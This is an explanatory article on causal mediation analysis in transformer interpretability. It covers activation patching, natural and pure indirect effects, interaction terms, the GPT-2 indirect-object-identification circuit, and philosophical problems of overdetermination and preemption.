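# Direct and indirect effects in neural network interventions: mediators, confounding and the limits of single-component edits

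## Total, direct and indirect effects inside a transformer

A neural language model turns a piece of text into a score for every word that might come next. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which internal parts of such a network produce a given behaviour. Its main tool is the intervention, in which researchers change the value of one part while the network runs and measure how much the output changes. The change can reach the output by several routes, because later parts of the network take the altered value as input and change too. The same problem arises in medicine, where a drug may act on a disease directly but may also give patients headaches for which they take aspirin, which then affects the disease too. Causal mediation analysis is the branch of statistics that separates such routes, and interpretability researchers have adopted its terms: total, direct and indirect effects.

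### The parts of the network

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector at each token position, called the residual stream. At first this vector holds only the token's identity and position. Each layer then adds two kinds of updates. Attention heads bring in information from other positions. Each head computes weights over the current and earlier positions, and "attends" to those with large weights. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately, through units called neurons. Heads, MLPs and neurons are all components, meaning parts that a researcher can intervene on. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in many of these experiments, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in total.

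McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write the update that layer $l$ makes at position $t$ as

$$z_t^l = z_t^{l-1} + a_t^l + m_t^l$$

where $z$ is the residual stream, $a$ the summed output of the layer's heads and $m$ the output of its MLP. After the last layer $L$ the network rescales the stream and multiplies it by a fixed matrix $W_U$, which gives the logits, one raw score per word in the vocabulary:

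$$\pi_t = \frac{z_t^L}{\sigma(z_t^L)}\, G\, W_U$$

Here $\sigma$ is the root mean square of the vector's entries and $G$ is a learned scaling. (GPT-2 uses a similar normalisation that also subtracts the mean.) A final softmax converts the logits into probabilities. Since every component adds its output to the same stream, the logits are a sum of contributions, one per component, if $\sigma$ stays fixed. When an intervention changes $\sigma$, all the contributions rescale together.

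### Why causal language fits

A structural causal model consists of variables and, for each variable, a function that computes its value from other variables. A trained network already has this form. McGrath and colleagues treat the prompt, written $u$, as the external condition and every activation and logit as a variable determined by it. An intervention, written $do(Z=z')$, replaces the function that normally computes $Z$ with the constant $z'$, and the network then recomputes everything that depends on $Z$. The survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) also builds on treating the computation graph as the causal graph.

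An epidemiologist cannot observe the same patient both with and without a drug, but an interpretability researcher can run the same sentence through a network under as many interventions as they like. The researcher also knows the network's causal structure down to the last parameter. However, the network has millions or billions of variables, and most have no known meaning. Estimating an effect is therefore seldom difficult, but it is difficult to tell which effect an experiment has estimated and what the result implies about the component.

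### Ablation and patching

Ablating a component means replacing its output with something uninformative. The crudest replacement is zero, which *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) implements by multiplying each component's output by a gate (1 for normal running, 0 for ablation) before the output joins the residual stream. But zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on the average output of earlier ones as a constant offset. For that reason, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, replaced outputs with their average over a reference set of prompts (mean ablation). They had also found that zeros gave noisy results. McGrath and colleagues instead inserted the component's output from another prompt (resample ablation) and averaged over 15 such prompts, because results varied considerably between prompts.

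Resample ablation is one form of activation patching, in which a researcher runs the network on one prompt while giving a component the value it takes on another. Other names for activation patching include interchange intervention, causal tracing and causal mediation analysis (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). *PatchLens* (2026) explains the procedure with three runs. In the first two, the network completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". In the third, it processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites the activation at one layer and position with its value from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts towards "Paris", that activation carried enough information to produce the answer in the new context.

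Researchers usually use "clean prompt" for the prompt that elicits the behaviour and "corrupted prompt" for a matched prompt that lacks or alters the crucial detail. Patching can go in either direction. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) defines noising as putting a corrupted value into a clean run, and denoising as putting a clean value into a corrupted run.

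Both need a measure of the output, commonly the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a competing wrong answer. If the right answer is "Mary" and the wrong one is "John", a component that makes every name more likely raises both logits but has little effect on their difference, which measures how much higher the network scores "Mary" than "John".

### Three effects of one component

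Suppose a researcher changes component $Z$ from its ordinary value $z$ to $z'$ on a prompt $u$, and let $Y$ be the output measure. McGrath and colleagues define the total effect as

$$TE = Y(u \mid do(Z=z')) - Y(u)$$

Ablating $Z$ measures its total effect. The altered output goes into the residual stream, and every later component is recomputed from the altered stream rather than held fixed.

The direct effect leaves those responses out. The researcher changes $Z$ but sets all the other variables, $M$, back to the values $m(u)$ that they had in the unmodified run:

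$$DE = Y(u \mid do(Z=z', M=m(u))) - Y(u)$$

In a transformer, a component's direct effect is its own term in the sum that makes up the logits. McGrath and colleagues approximate it by passing the component's output alone through the final matrix, with $\sigma$ frozen. The prediction for the next word comes from the residual stream at the last position, so a component at any other position has a direct effect of zero and can influence the prediction only through at least one later attention head.

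The indirect effect is the complement. The component keeps its ordinary value while the variables after it take the values $\tilde{m}$ that they would have had if the component had changed:

$$IE = Y(u \mid do(Z=z, M=\tilde{m})) - Y(u)$$

In their published definition, McGrath and colleagues describe $\tilde{m}$ in words as the ablation values of $M$, but their formula takes $\tilde{m}$ from a run on the alternative prompt. The two readings can give different answers, as a small example shows.

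An example network has an early head A, a later head B and a remainder C that does not depend on A. If we ignore normalisation, the logit difference $y$ is the sum of their contributions. On the clean prompt, A contributes 2. B responds to A's output and contributes half as much as A, which is 1. C also contributes 1, so $y = 4$. On the corrupted prompt, all three contribute 0. The intervention sets A to its corrupted value, 0, in the clean run.

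- With B free to respond, B falls to 0 and $y = 0 + 0 + 1 = 1$. The total effect is $-3$.
- With B held at 1, $y = 0 + 1 + 1 = 2$. The direct effect is $-2$.
- With A restored to 2 and B left at 0, $y = 2 + 0 + 1 = 3$. The indirect effect is $-1$.

The published formula takes every other variable from the corrupted prompt, which would also set C to 0. The indirect effect would then be $-2$, part of which is not caused by A. With the ablation values, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect, but only because the toy network is a plain sum. They may not add up when later components combine their inputs non-linearly.

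Indirect effects can also oppose direct ones. Suppose B contributes 2 minus A's contribution. The clean run gives $2 + 0 + 1 = 3$ and the ablated run gives $0 + 2 + 1 = 3$. The total effect of ablating A is now zero, although the direct effect is still $-2$. In real networks, this pattern is known as self-repair.

### The same words for a different cause

So far we have treated the component as the cause. Much of the literature instead treats the prompt as the cause and the component as the mediator, the variable through which the cause acts. Both approaches use the terms total, direct and indirect effect, and mistaking one approach for the other causes much confusion.

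In the first version of the toy network, switching from the clean to the corrupted prompt lowers $y$ from 4 to 0, a total effect of 4. The indirect effect is the part that passes through A. To measure it, the researcher keeps the clean prompt and sets only A to its corrupted value, which lowers $y$ to 1, a fall of 3. The direct effect is the part that avoids A, measured by running the corrupted prompt with A held at its clean value. A then contributes 2, B contributes 1 and C contributes 0, so $y = 3$, a fall of 1.

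| Fall in logit difference | Cause: head A. Mediator: head B | Cause: the prompt. Mediator: head A |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | 3 | 4 |
| Direct effect | 2 | 1 |
| Indirect effect | 1 | 3 |

The run that ended at $y = 1$ appears in both columns. It gives both the total effect of A and the indirect effect of the prompt through A.

Published papers differ in whether they call this effect total or indirect. Mueller and colleagues define the indirect effect as the output with the component intact minus the output with it altered. McGrath and colleagues call the same difference, with the opposite sign, the total effect. In their experiments, McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of one attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family with its value on another prompt, and reported total effects. Vaidvanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of single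 heads in GPT-2 and other models with their values on a corrupted prompt, and reported natural indirect effects. The two studies differ in the size of the component and the output measure, but they use the same intervention.

Both usages are acceptable, but a conclusion that holds under one may not hold under the other. A reader who learns that a head has a large indirect effect may infer that it works by influencing later heads. That inference doesn't follow when the prompt is the cause, because a head that adds its answer straight to the logits will have a large indirect effect even if no later component uses its output. Checking the preposition helps avoid this mistake, since the indirect effect *of* a head acts through later components, while the indirect effect *through* a head is the prompt's influence passing through that head.

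### How mediation analysis came to language models

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) introduced the second usage to the field in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, a study of gender bias. They took the computer scientist Judea Pearl's aspirin example and replaced the aspirin with a neuron or an attention head. Given "The nurse said that", GPT-2 assigned a probability of about 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she", a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. Given "The man said that", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change in this ratio, here $13.1/0.14 - 1 \approx 92.6$.

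To measure the indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set a neuron at that word's position to the value it takes when the word is "man". They called the resulting proportional change the natural indirect effect, though Vaidvanathan and colleagues use that name for the patch in the opposite direction. To measure the direct effect, they put "man" in the prompt and held the neuron at its "nurse" value. They repeated this over 2,873 prompts, made from 17 sentence templates and 169 professions.

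For attention heads, they used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", followed by either "was caring" or "was screaming", and swapped "she" for "he". They altered the heads' attention weights, not their outputs. The experiment therefore shows the effect of changing where in the sentence a head attends, but it does not separately change the information the head takes from those positions.

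The effects were concentrated in a small share of the network's heads and neurons. In GPT-2 small, intervening on ten heads, chosen one at a time by how much each added to the effect, matched the effect of intervening on all 144. The first six chosen were in layers 4 and 5. Intervening on about 4% of neurons matched the effect of intervening on all of them. An untrained copy of the network showed almost no bias effect, so the pattern came from training rather than the architecture.

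Heads and neurons differed sharply in how their effects combined. When Vig and colleagues added up the effects of single heads, the sum was within about 11% of the effect of changing all heads at once. For neurons in GPT-2 small, the single effects summed to 4.0, under 4% of the joint effect of 112.3. Some of that gap may come from the measure. If two neurons each triple the ratio independently, each has an effect of 2 by this definition, but together they multiply the ratio by nine and have an effect of 8. Vig and colleagues do report that their results were robust to the choice of metric. Either way, the result was early evidence that adding up the effects of separate interventions can greatly underestimate their joint effect.

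They also found that the direct and indirect effects of attention heads roughly added up to the total effect. This surprised them because the model is so non-linear, and they noted that this additivity depends on the prompt change and the mediator not interacting.

*Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to subject-verb agreement, changing "author" to "authors" and measuring the preference for the matching verb form. Total effects were between 1,000 and 5,000 when the subject and verb were adjacent. Results for GPT-2's neurons suggested two mechanisms, one of them active only when the subject and verb are adjacent, but results for attention heads showed no consistent pattern. Mueller and colleagues credit the 2020 paper with popularising this kind of causal work and encouraging the search for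 specific components responsible for particular behaviours.

### Indirect object identification

The most closely studied behaviour in this literature is a sentence-completion task that Wang and colleagues named indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a competent reader continues with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object (IO) and John is the subject (S). Wang and colleagues label John's two mentions S1 and S2, and the last token, where the network has to produce its answer, END.

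GPT-2 small does well at the task. Over 100,000 prompts built from 15 templates, the correct name's logit exceeded the other name's by 3.56 on average and was higher 99.3% of the time. Across the whole vocabulary, however, the correct name's probability averaged only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the task to examine the prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong, and puts the model's accuracy at 79.7%.

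Wang and colleagues corrupted prompts by replacing the names with three unrelated ones, so that no name repeats and no single answer is right. Using interventions of this kind, they identified a circuit, a set of components that together carry out most of the behaviour. The circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes. Heads are numbered by layer and then by position within the layer, both counted from zero, so head 9.6 is at position 6 in layer 9.

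| Class of head | Position | What it does | Main route to the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | Word after S1 | Copies information about S1 onto the next position | Induction heads |
| Duplicate token | S2 | Attends to S1 and signals that the name has occurred before | S-inhibition heads |
| Induction | S2 | Attends to the word after S1 and signals the same repetition | S-inhibition heads |
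| S-inhibition (7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10) | END | Attends to S2 and steers name movers away from the subject | Name movers |
| Name mover (9.6, 9.9, 10.0) | END | Attends to the IO and copies that name | Direct |
| Negative name mover (10.7, 11.10) | END | Attends to names and lowers their logits | Direct |
| Backup name mover | END | Takes over the copying when name movers are ablated | Direct, after ablation |

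In outline, the circuit finds the name that occurs twice, suppresses it and outputs the other name. The evidence for each role includes more than a drop in the logit difference. To test copying, Wang and colleagues simulated a head attending entirely to one name and checked whether that name was among its five highest logits. It was more than 95% of the time for the name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the negative name movers, they reversed the sign of the output, and the name was in the top five 98% of the time. When they corrupted the S-inhibition heads' input to the name movers, the name movers attended more to John and less to Mary.

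The duplicate token and induction heads passed on mainly the position where the repeated name first appeared, and little about which name it was. Corrupting the position information in their outputs reproduced at least 88% of the damage done by patching the S-inhibition heads, while changing the name but not its position reproduced less than 8%.

If the network relies on repetition to rule out the subject, repeating the indirect object too should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause. The logit difference fell to 1.23, and the network ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time. An extra sentence about John did not have this effect. They acknowledged that someone could have devised these prompts without knowing the circuit, so the test supports the general account more than the role of any one head.

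The circuit also shows why one measure of importance is not enough. Duplicate token heads act at S2, but the network's answer is read at END, so their direct effect is zero by construction, however much the task depends on them. A researcher who ranked heads by direct effect alone would find the name movers but miss the heads that determine which name they move. Ranking by total effect finds these earlier heads, but it can underestimate a name mover's importance if backup heads compensate when it is removed.

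The role of MLPs is a large gap in this account, because Wang and colleagues intervened only on attention heads when they traced the circuit. In preliminary tests, ablating any one MLP after the first layer left performance largely intact, but ablating all of them together left the network unable to do the task.

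## What the theory of mediation says one patch measures

Activation patching gives one number per component, the difference in output between two runs. The definitions needed to interpret that number come from epidemiology. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, considered an exposure that affects a disease both directly and through an intermediate variable. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) gives the example of quitting smoking, which may prevent heart attacks partly by reducing hypertension. A doctor may ask what fraction of the benefit does not depend on the reduction in hypertension.

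Robins and Greenland showed that adjusting statistically for the intermediate variable, the usual way to estimate direct effects, can give biased answers. A randomised crossover trial, in which each patient spends one period with the exposure and one without, also cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. Separating them depends on knowing how a patient would fare when exposed but with the blood pressure they would have had if unexposed, and the reverse. The trial shows only how the patient fares when exposed and when unexposed.

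*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) explains why the intermediate variable has to take each patient's own value. Suppose a patient takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, and the drug works only in combination with aspirin. If a trial gives everyone the same dose of aspirin, the drug helps this patient, and Pearl calls the benefit a controlled direct effect. If aspirin stays at the level the patient would choose without the drug, which is none, the drug does nothing, so its natural direct effect is zero. Indirect effects have only a natural version, because holding variables fixed cannot block the direct route. Isolating the indirect route would require withholding the drug and giving the patient the aspirin they would have taken with it.

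Researchers can rarely run that experiment on people, so much of the literature concerns the assumptions under which population data can replace it. Pearl's formula for the natural direct effect assumes that the background causes of different variables are independent. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2020) explains direct effects in terms of interventions. Interpretability researchers can skip this debate when they want the effects for a given pair of prompts, because they can rerun the network and observe the missing outcomes.

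### Four runs of one network

Let $a$ be the clean prompt, $a'$ the corrupted prompt and $M$ the component under study, with values $M(a)$ and $M(a')$ on the two prompts. Let $Y$ be the output measure, usually the logit difference. Each prompt can be run with either value of $M$, which gives four runs.

| Prompt | Component's value | Output | Name of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | $Y(a)$ | Clean run |
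| Clean | Corrupted | $Y(a, M(a'))$ | Noising |
| Corrupted | Clean | $Y(a', M(a))$ | Denoising |
| Corrupted | Corrupted | $Y(a')$ | Corrupted run |

Vaidvanathan and colleagues define three effects as differences between these outputs:

$$NIE = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a'))$$

$$PIE = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')$$

$$PDE = Y(a, M(a')) - Y(a')$$

The natural indirect effect (NIE) is the output lost when one component alone takes its corrupted value in a clean run. The pure indirect effect (PIE) is the output gained when one component alone takes its clean value in a corrupted run. The pure direct effect (PDE) is what the rest of the clean prompt adds while the component stays at its corrupted value. A fourth quantity, the interaction (INT), uses all four outputs:

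$$INT = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a')$$

Subtracting PIE from NIE leaves exactly these four terms, so

$$NIE = PIE + INT$$

The total effect (TE) is $Y(a) - Y(a')$. Adding and subtracting the noised output splits it in two:

$$TE = [Y(a) - Y(a, M(a'))] + [Y(a, M(a')) - Y(a')] = NIE + PDE$$

Replacing NIE with PIE + INT then gives

$$TE = PIE + PDE + INT$$

Here, the total effect (TE) is the effect of changing the whole prompt. The total effect of ablating one component is a different quantity, equal to the natural indirect effect (NIE) with its sign reversed.

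In the earlier example network, where B contributed half as much as A and C was independent, the four runs give 4, 1, 3 and 0. NIE and PIE are both 3, PDE is 1 and INT is 0. Noising and denoising give the same result because the network only adds its components' contributions.

When INT is not zero, the component's effect depends on the state of the bypass, meaning all the routes from the prompt to the output that go around the component. NIE measures the component's effect with the bypass in its clean state, and PIE measures it with the bypass in its corrupted state. The bypass's effect also depends on the component's state, and INT is equally the change in that effect when the component goes from corrupted to clean. The arithmetic doesn't determine whether INT is direct or indirect, since TE can be written as NIE plus PDE, which counts INT as indirect, or as PIE plus the remainder, which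 counts it as direct.

The two effects can have opposite signs. Vaidvanathan and colleagues cite a medical parallel, a study in which alcohol appeared to promote *H. pylori* infection in younger people and prevent it in older ones.

The decomposition applies only when the replacement value is the one the component takes on a specific corrupted prompt. Zero ablation and mean ablation usually insert a value that the component doesn't take on any prompt. They still measure a loss of output, but they don't define a PIE or INT, as Vaidvanathan and colleagues point out about the mean ablations that Wang and colleagues used.

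### One name for two effects

The term "natural indirect effect" has two meanings, which correspond to opposite patches. Pearl adopted Robins and Greenland's definition of the "pure" direct effect but renamed it "natural". He defined the natural indirect effect with the treatment held at its baseline value, which in patching is denoising. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele went back to "pure" for that quantity and used "natural indirect effect" for the version with the treatment present, which is noising. Vaidvanathan and colleagues follow VanderWeele because noising is more common in interpretability.

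| Difference between runs | Vaidvanathan and colleagues | Pearl |
|---|---|---|
| $Y(a) - Y(a, M(a'))$ | Natural indirect effect (NIE) | Minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse change |
| $Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')$ | Pure indirect effect (PIE) | Natural indirect effect |
| $Y(a, M(a')) - Y(a')$ | Pure direct effect (PDE) | Natural direct effect |

The top-right entry explains Pearl's theorem that the total effect of a change equals its indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change. In a linear system, reversing a change only flips the sign of its effect, so the total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects. In a non-linear system, going from corrupted to clean and going from clean to corrupted are different experiments, because their effects can differ by more than sign.

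VanderWeele calls INT by an older name, mediated interaction, and *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* writes it with the same four outcomes. Epidemiologists also use the identity NIE = PIE + INT in practice. *The mediating role of the venules between smoking and ischemic stroke* applies it to smoking, with the width of small veins as the mediator.

### AND gates and OR gates

Two tiny networks show how far NIE and PIE can diverge. In each, the output depends on a component and its bypass, both of which are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt. One network is an OR gate, which outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and the other is an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both are.

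| | OR gate | AND gate |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 1 | 1 |
| Noising the component | 1 | 0 |
| Denoising the component | 1 | 0 |
| Corrupted run | 0 | 0 |
| NIE | 0 | 1 |
| PIE | 1 | 0 |
| PDE | 1 | 0 |
| INT | −1 | 1 |
| TE | 1 | 1 |

Noising misses the component in the OR gate because the bypass still carries a 1, which keeps the output at 1. A researcher who relied on NIE would conclude that the component does nothing. In the AND gate, denoising misses the component because restoring its clean value doesn't change the output while the bypass is still corrupted. The total effect is 1 in both networks, so a researcher can't tell them apart from the outputs of the unpatched runs.

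Heimersheim and Nanda used these gates to argue that noising tests whether a component's clean value is necessary to maintain the behaviour, while denoising tests whether that value is sufficient to restore the behaviour. They suggest that AND structures arise in transformers when a later head depends on an earlier one, and OR structures when heads work in parallel, as redundant backup heads do.

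Some components of GPT-2 small resemble inputs to each gate. On IOI prompts, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found a PIE of 2.575 for name mover 9.9 but an NIE of 0.294. Its INT is therefore −2.281, and it resembles an input to an OR gate. The duplicate token heads have PIEs near zero and positive INTs, as an input to an AND gate would.

Pearl's aspirin patient is also an AND gate. So is an example by Pearl and Mackenzie, repeated in *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates*, in which a drug activates a protein and the two together cure a disease. Neither works alone, so the direct effect and Pearl's indirect effect (the PIE) are both zero, even though the drug cures the patient. Under VanderWeele's convention, the indirect effect is 1, the whole benefit.

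Heimersheim and Nanda also give a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the second layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompts consist of random words. Noising shows that the head, the neuron and both word embeddings are all necessary. Denoising finds only the neuron, because its clean value already reflects what the head and the embeddings contributed, so patching it restores the answer without restoring them. A successful denoising experiment therefore shows that a component carries enough information to restore the answer, but not which earlier components produced that information.

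### The recanting witness

Both gates need a bypass, and every component in a transformer has one. The relevant theory is that of path-specific effects, which generalise direct and indirect effects to any chosen set of routes. Pearl defined these effects in 2001 by letting a change spread along the chosen routes while every other connection carries its baseline value. He left open which of them researchers can estimate from experiments.

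*Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) gives a medical example. The AIDS drug AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and both pneumonia and antibiotics affect survival. Suppose we want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took antibiotics as though they had never received AZT. We then have to give pneumonia two values at once, its value with AZT for its direct effect on survival and its value without AZT for its effect on antibiotic use. Avin and colleagues call such a variable a recanting witness, after a witness who changes their story.

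Formally, a variable is a recanting witness if the cause influences it along a chosen route and it influences the outcome along both a chosen route and an excluded one. Avin and colleagues proved that no set of experiments can determine the path-specific effect when there is a recanting witness. Without one, experiments are enough if no two variables share a hidden cause. The same study could therefore answer the parallel question about painkillers, which AZT patients take for headaches, because in this model headaches affect survival only through painkillers.

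The proof uses two models in which the treatment lowers the share of people with some condition from two thirds to one third. In the first model, the treatment removes the condition from the two thirds who have it and causes it in the other third. In the second, it removes the condition from one third of people and leaves everyone else unchanged. No experiment on groups can distinguish the models, because each person is either treated or not, but their path-specific effects differ.

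In a transformer, the residual stream that enters a layer is the recanting witness. Each attention head in the layer takes the stream as input, and the skip connection also carries it past the layer's components to later layers. Isolating the effect through one head would require giving that head the clean stream while the paths around it carry the corrupted one. Those paths include the other heads in the layer. For an MLP, the path around it is the stream that already includes the layer's attention output.

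Vaidvanathan and colleagues take this as a principled reason to doubt that the NIE isolates a component's contribution. The argument is sound, but the isolated effect can still be measured in a network. Avin and colleagues' result concerns experiments on populations, where nobody can observe the same individual under both treatments. Denoising can combine both conditions, because it takes the component's value from a run with a clean stream and inserts it into a run with a corrupted one. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the PIE equals the path-specific effect through the component with the bypass blocked at its corrupted values. Because of the recanting witness, "the effect through this component" is incomplete until one specifies the state of the bypass, and noising and denoising specify different states.

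Avin and colleagues note that linear models are an exception, because experiments can identify path-specific effects in them even when a recanting witness is present. INT vanishes in linear networks for a related reason.

### Interaction as curvature

The simplest network with an interaction multiplies its inputs. Let the bypass supply $r$ on the clean prompt and $r'$ on the corrupted one, let the component supply $m$ and $m'$, and let the output be their product. Then

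$$INT = rm - r'm - rm' + r'm' = (r - r')(m - m')$$

The interaction is the change in the bypass multiplied by the change in the component. If either stays the same, there is no interaction.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues proved a version of this for any smooth network. Let $\delta_M$ be the change in the component's output between the corrupted and the clean prompt, let $\delta_B$ be the change in what the bypass carries, and let $\Psi$ be the function that turns the residual stream at that point into the output measure. The stream's values in the four runs are the corners of a parallelogram $P$ with sides $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$. Any point of $P$ has the form $z' + s\delta_M + t\delta_B$, where $z'$ is the corrupted corner and $s$ and $t$ are between 0 and 1.

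Moving $s$ from 0 to 1 makes the component clean. Doing so with $t = 1$ gives the NIE, and with $t = 0$ it gives the PIE. INT is the difference between these two changes, so it measures how the slope in one direction varies as one moves in the other. Applying the fundamental theorem of calculus twice gives

$$INT = \delta_M^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_B$$

where $\bar{H}$ is the Hessian of $\Psi$ (the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes how the function curves) averaged over the parallelogram. It follows that

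$$|INT| \le \|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|\,\max_{z \in P}\|\nabla^2\Psi(z)\|$$

The norm of the Hessian is the largest curvature in any direction. The interaction can therefore be large only if changing the prompt moves both the component and the bypass in a region where the later layers are curved. The usual parts of a transformer, including softmax, GELU activations and layer normalisation, are smooth enough for the result to hold.

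The sign of the curvature also matters. Suppose the output is a logistic function, which is S-shaped and levels off at 0 and 1. Its input is −3 on the corrupted prompt, and the component and the bypass each add 6. Denoising the component moves the input from −3 to 3 and raises the output from 0.047 to 0.953, so the PIE is about 0.91. Noising it moves the input from 9 to 3, where the curve is nearly flat, so the NIE is about 0.05. INT is therefore about −0.86, and the function acts as a graded OR gate. If the corrupted input were −9 instead, neither addition alone would raise the output much, and the same function would act as an AND gate with a positive INT.

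INT is exactly zero if the component or the bypass takes the same value on both prompts. It is also zero if their effects on the output add up over the parallelogram, as they do when $\Psi$ is affine (linear plus a constant). INT can be zero even when neither condition holds, because positive curvature in one region can cancel negative curvature in another. A zero INT therefore does not prove that the later layers process the component and the bypass independently.

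Experiments fit the theory reasonably well. For six heads in the IOI circuit, Vaidvanathan and colleagues moved the patched activation gradually from its clean to corrupted value, and the size of INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance. They also tested 129 programs compiled into transformers with Tracr, which produces networks with a known algorithm. INT was below $10^{-5}$ for every component and input pair in 99 of them. Tracr keeps each variable in its own part of the residual stream, so components seldom interact unless the program itself combines their outputs. Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on such networks, and the result suggests that those tests omit a difficulty found in real language models.

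The bound also explains the near-additivity that surprised Vig and colleagues. Their prompts for attention heads differed by a single pronoun, so both $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$ were small. When prompts differ more, ranking heads by NIE can give a very different order from ranking them by PIE.

In practice, though, the definition is more useful than the bound, because running the network four times gives INT exactly and is easier than finding the maximum curvature over a parallelogram. All components share the clean and corrupted runs, so noising each of the 144 heads of GPT-2 small takes 146 runs per prompt pair, and adding the denoising runs brings the total to 290.

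### Two rocks and one bottle

Philosophers knew that the OR gate posed a problem for theories of causation long before it came up in neural networks. The counterfactual theory goes back to David Hume, and David Lewis made it precise in 1973. Under this theory, one event depends causally on another if the first would not have happened without the second. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) argues that interpretability researchers have adopted the theory without paying enough attention to its known failures.

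His first example comes from the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, both rocks hit it at the same moment, and it shatters. If either of them had not thrown, the other's rock would still have broken it, so neither throw passes the counterfactual test, although together they broke the bottle. This is overdetermination, where an effect has several causes and each would have been enough on its own.

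In a variation, Suzy's rock shatters the bottle before Billy's arrives. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later. This is preemption, and Mueller identifies it with backup heads and the self-repair that McGrath and colleagues observed.

Mueller writes that ablation would find Suzy's rock but not Billy's. But if the only outcome measured is whether the bottle breaks, ablation would find neither, since the bottle still breaks when either rock is removed. His description fits language models better because compensation in them is usually incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda observe that a backup head that restores most of a lost contribution still leaves a visible drop.

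The four-run test gives different results for the two stories. The clean prompt corresponds to both children throwing and the corrupted prompt to neither. Under overdetermination, each throw has an NIE of 0 and a PIE of 1, so denoising finds both. Under preemption, Suzy's rock has the same scores, but the component that corresponds to Billy's is his rock's impact on the bottle. His rock doesn't hit the bottle in either run, because Suzy's gets there first in the clean run and nobody throws in the corrupted run. The impact therefore has a value of 0 on both prompts, so patching it in either direction changes nothing, and its NIE, PIE and INT are all zero. Single-component patching between these two prompts cannot detect a completely idle backup. To find it, a researcher has to ablate the primary component first and then look for which components become active. Real backup heads are seldom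 completely idle, so their scores need not be exactly zero.

Mueller expects overdetermination to be common in networks because one layer contains many neurons, some of which are likely to have similar effects. He cites evidence that researchers can prune or compress trained models with little loss of performance. In his example, two neurons feed a third whose response levels off, so removing either one has little effect, as with the logistic function above. If one neuron responds to geographical terms and the other to political ones, a narrow set of prompts about countries may not distinguish them, but more varied prompts could.

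In 2024, Mueller acknowledged that no one had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination, as opposed to preemption, in a large language model. He also acknowledged that causes in networks usually add up, so that each makes a measurable difference. But he argued that missing even a few components can matter. If networks encode some kinds of behaviour more redundantly than others, ablation will systematically miss those kinds, making the results biased as well as incomplete. Continuous measurements do not remove the problem, because researchers commonly apply a threshold to decide which components belong to a circuit.

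Mueller's main remedy, which Heimersheim and Nanda had already recommended, is to patch in both directions and count a component as a cause if either patch has an effect. This works for both gates but fails for an idle backup, and it can fail for an active component too. Suppose the output is 1 if either a component C and its partner are both 1 or a third component is 1. The clean prompt sets all three to 1, and the corrupted prompt sets them to 0. Noising C has no effect because the third component is enough, and denoising C has no effect because its partner is still 0. NIE, PIE and INT are all zero, even though C is half of a working mechanism. For such cases, Mueller suggests searching over sets of components, using greedy methods to limit the computation, and practicing on toy models with built-in overdetermination and preemption.

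### Effects that do not chain

Mueller's second objection is that, in a circuit, component C may not depend on A even if C depends on B and B depends on A. Another of Hall's examples shows why. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. Survival depends on ducking, and ducking depends on the boulder, but survival does not depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have survived without it.

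Mueller quotes conditions from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern under which dependence is transitive, so that if B depends on A and C depends on B, then C depends on A. In one version, every route from A to C passes through B, and A can bring about any value that B can take. Components in a transformer rarely meet these conditions, since there are many routes around any single head or neuron. Every route from earlier layers to later ones does pass through the whole residual stream after a layer, but the stream is too large to interpret easily. Mueller therefore advises treating each connection in a circuit as a fact about only the two components it joins, and assuming nothing about pairs that the circuit does not connect directly.

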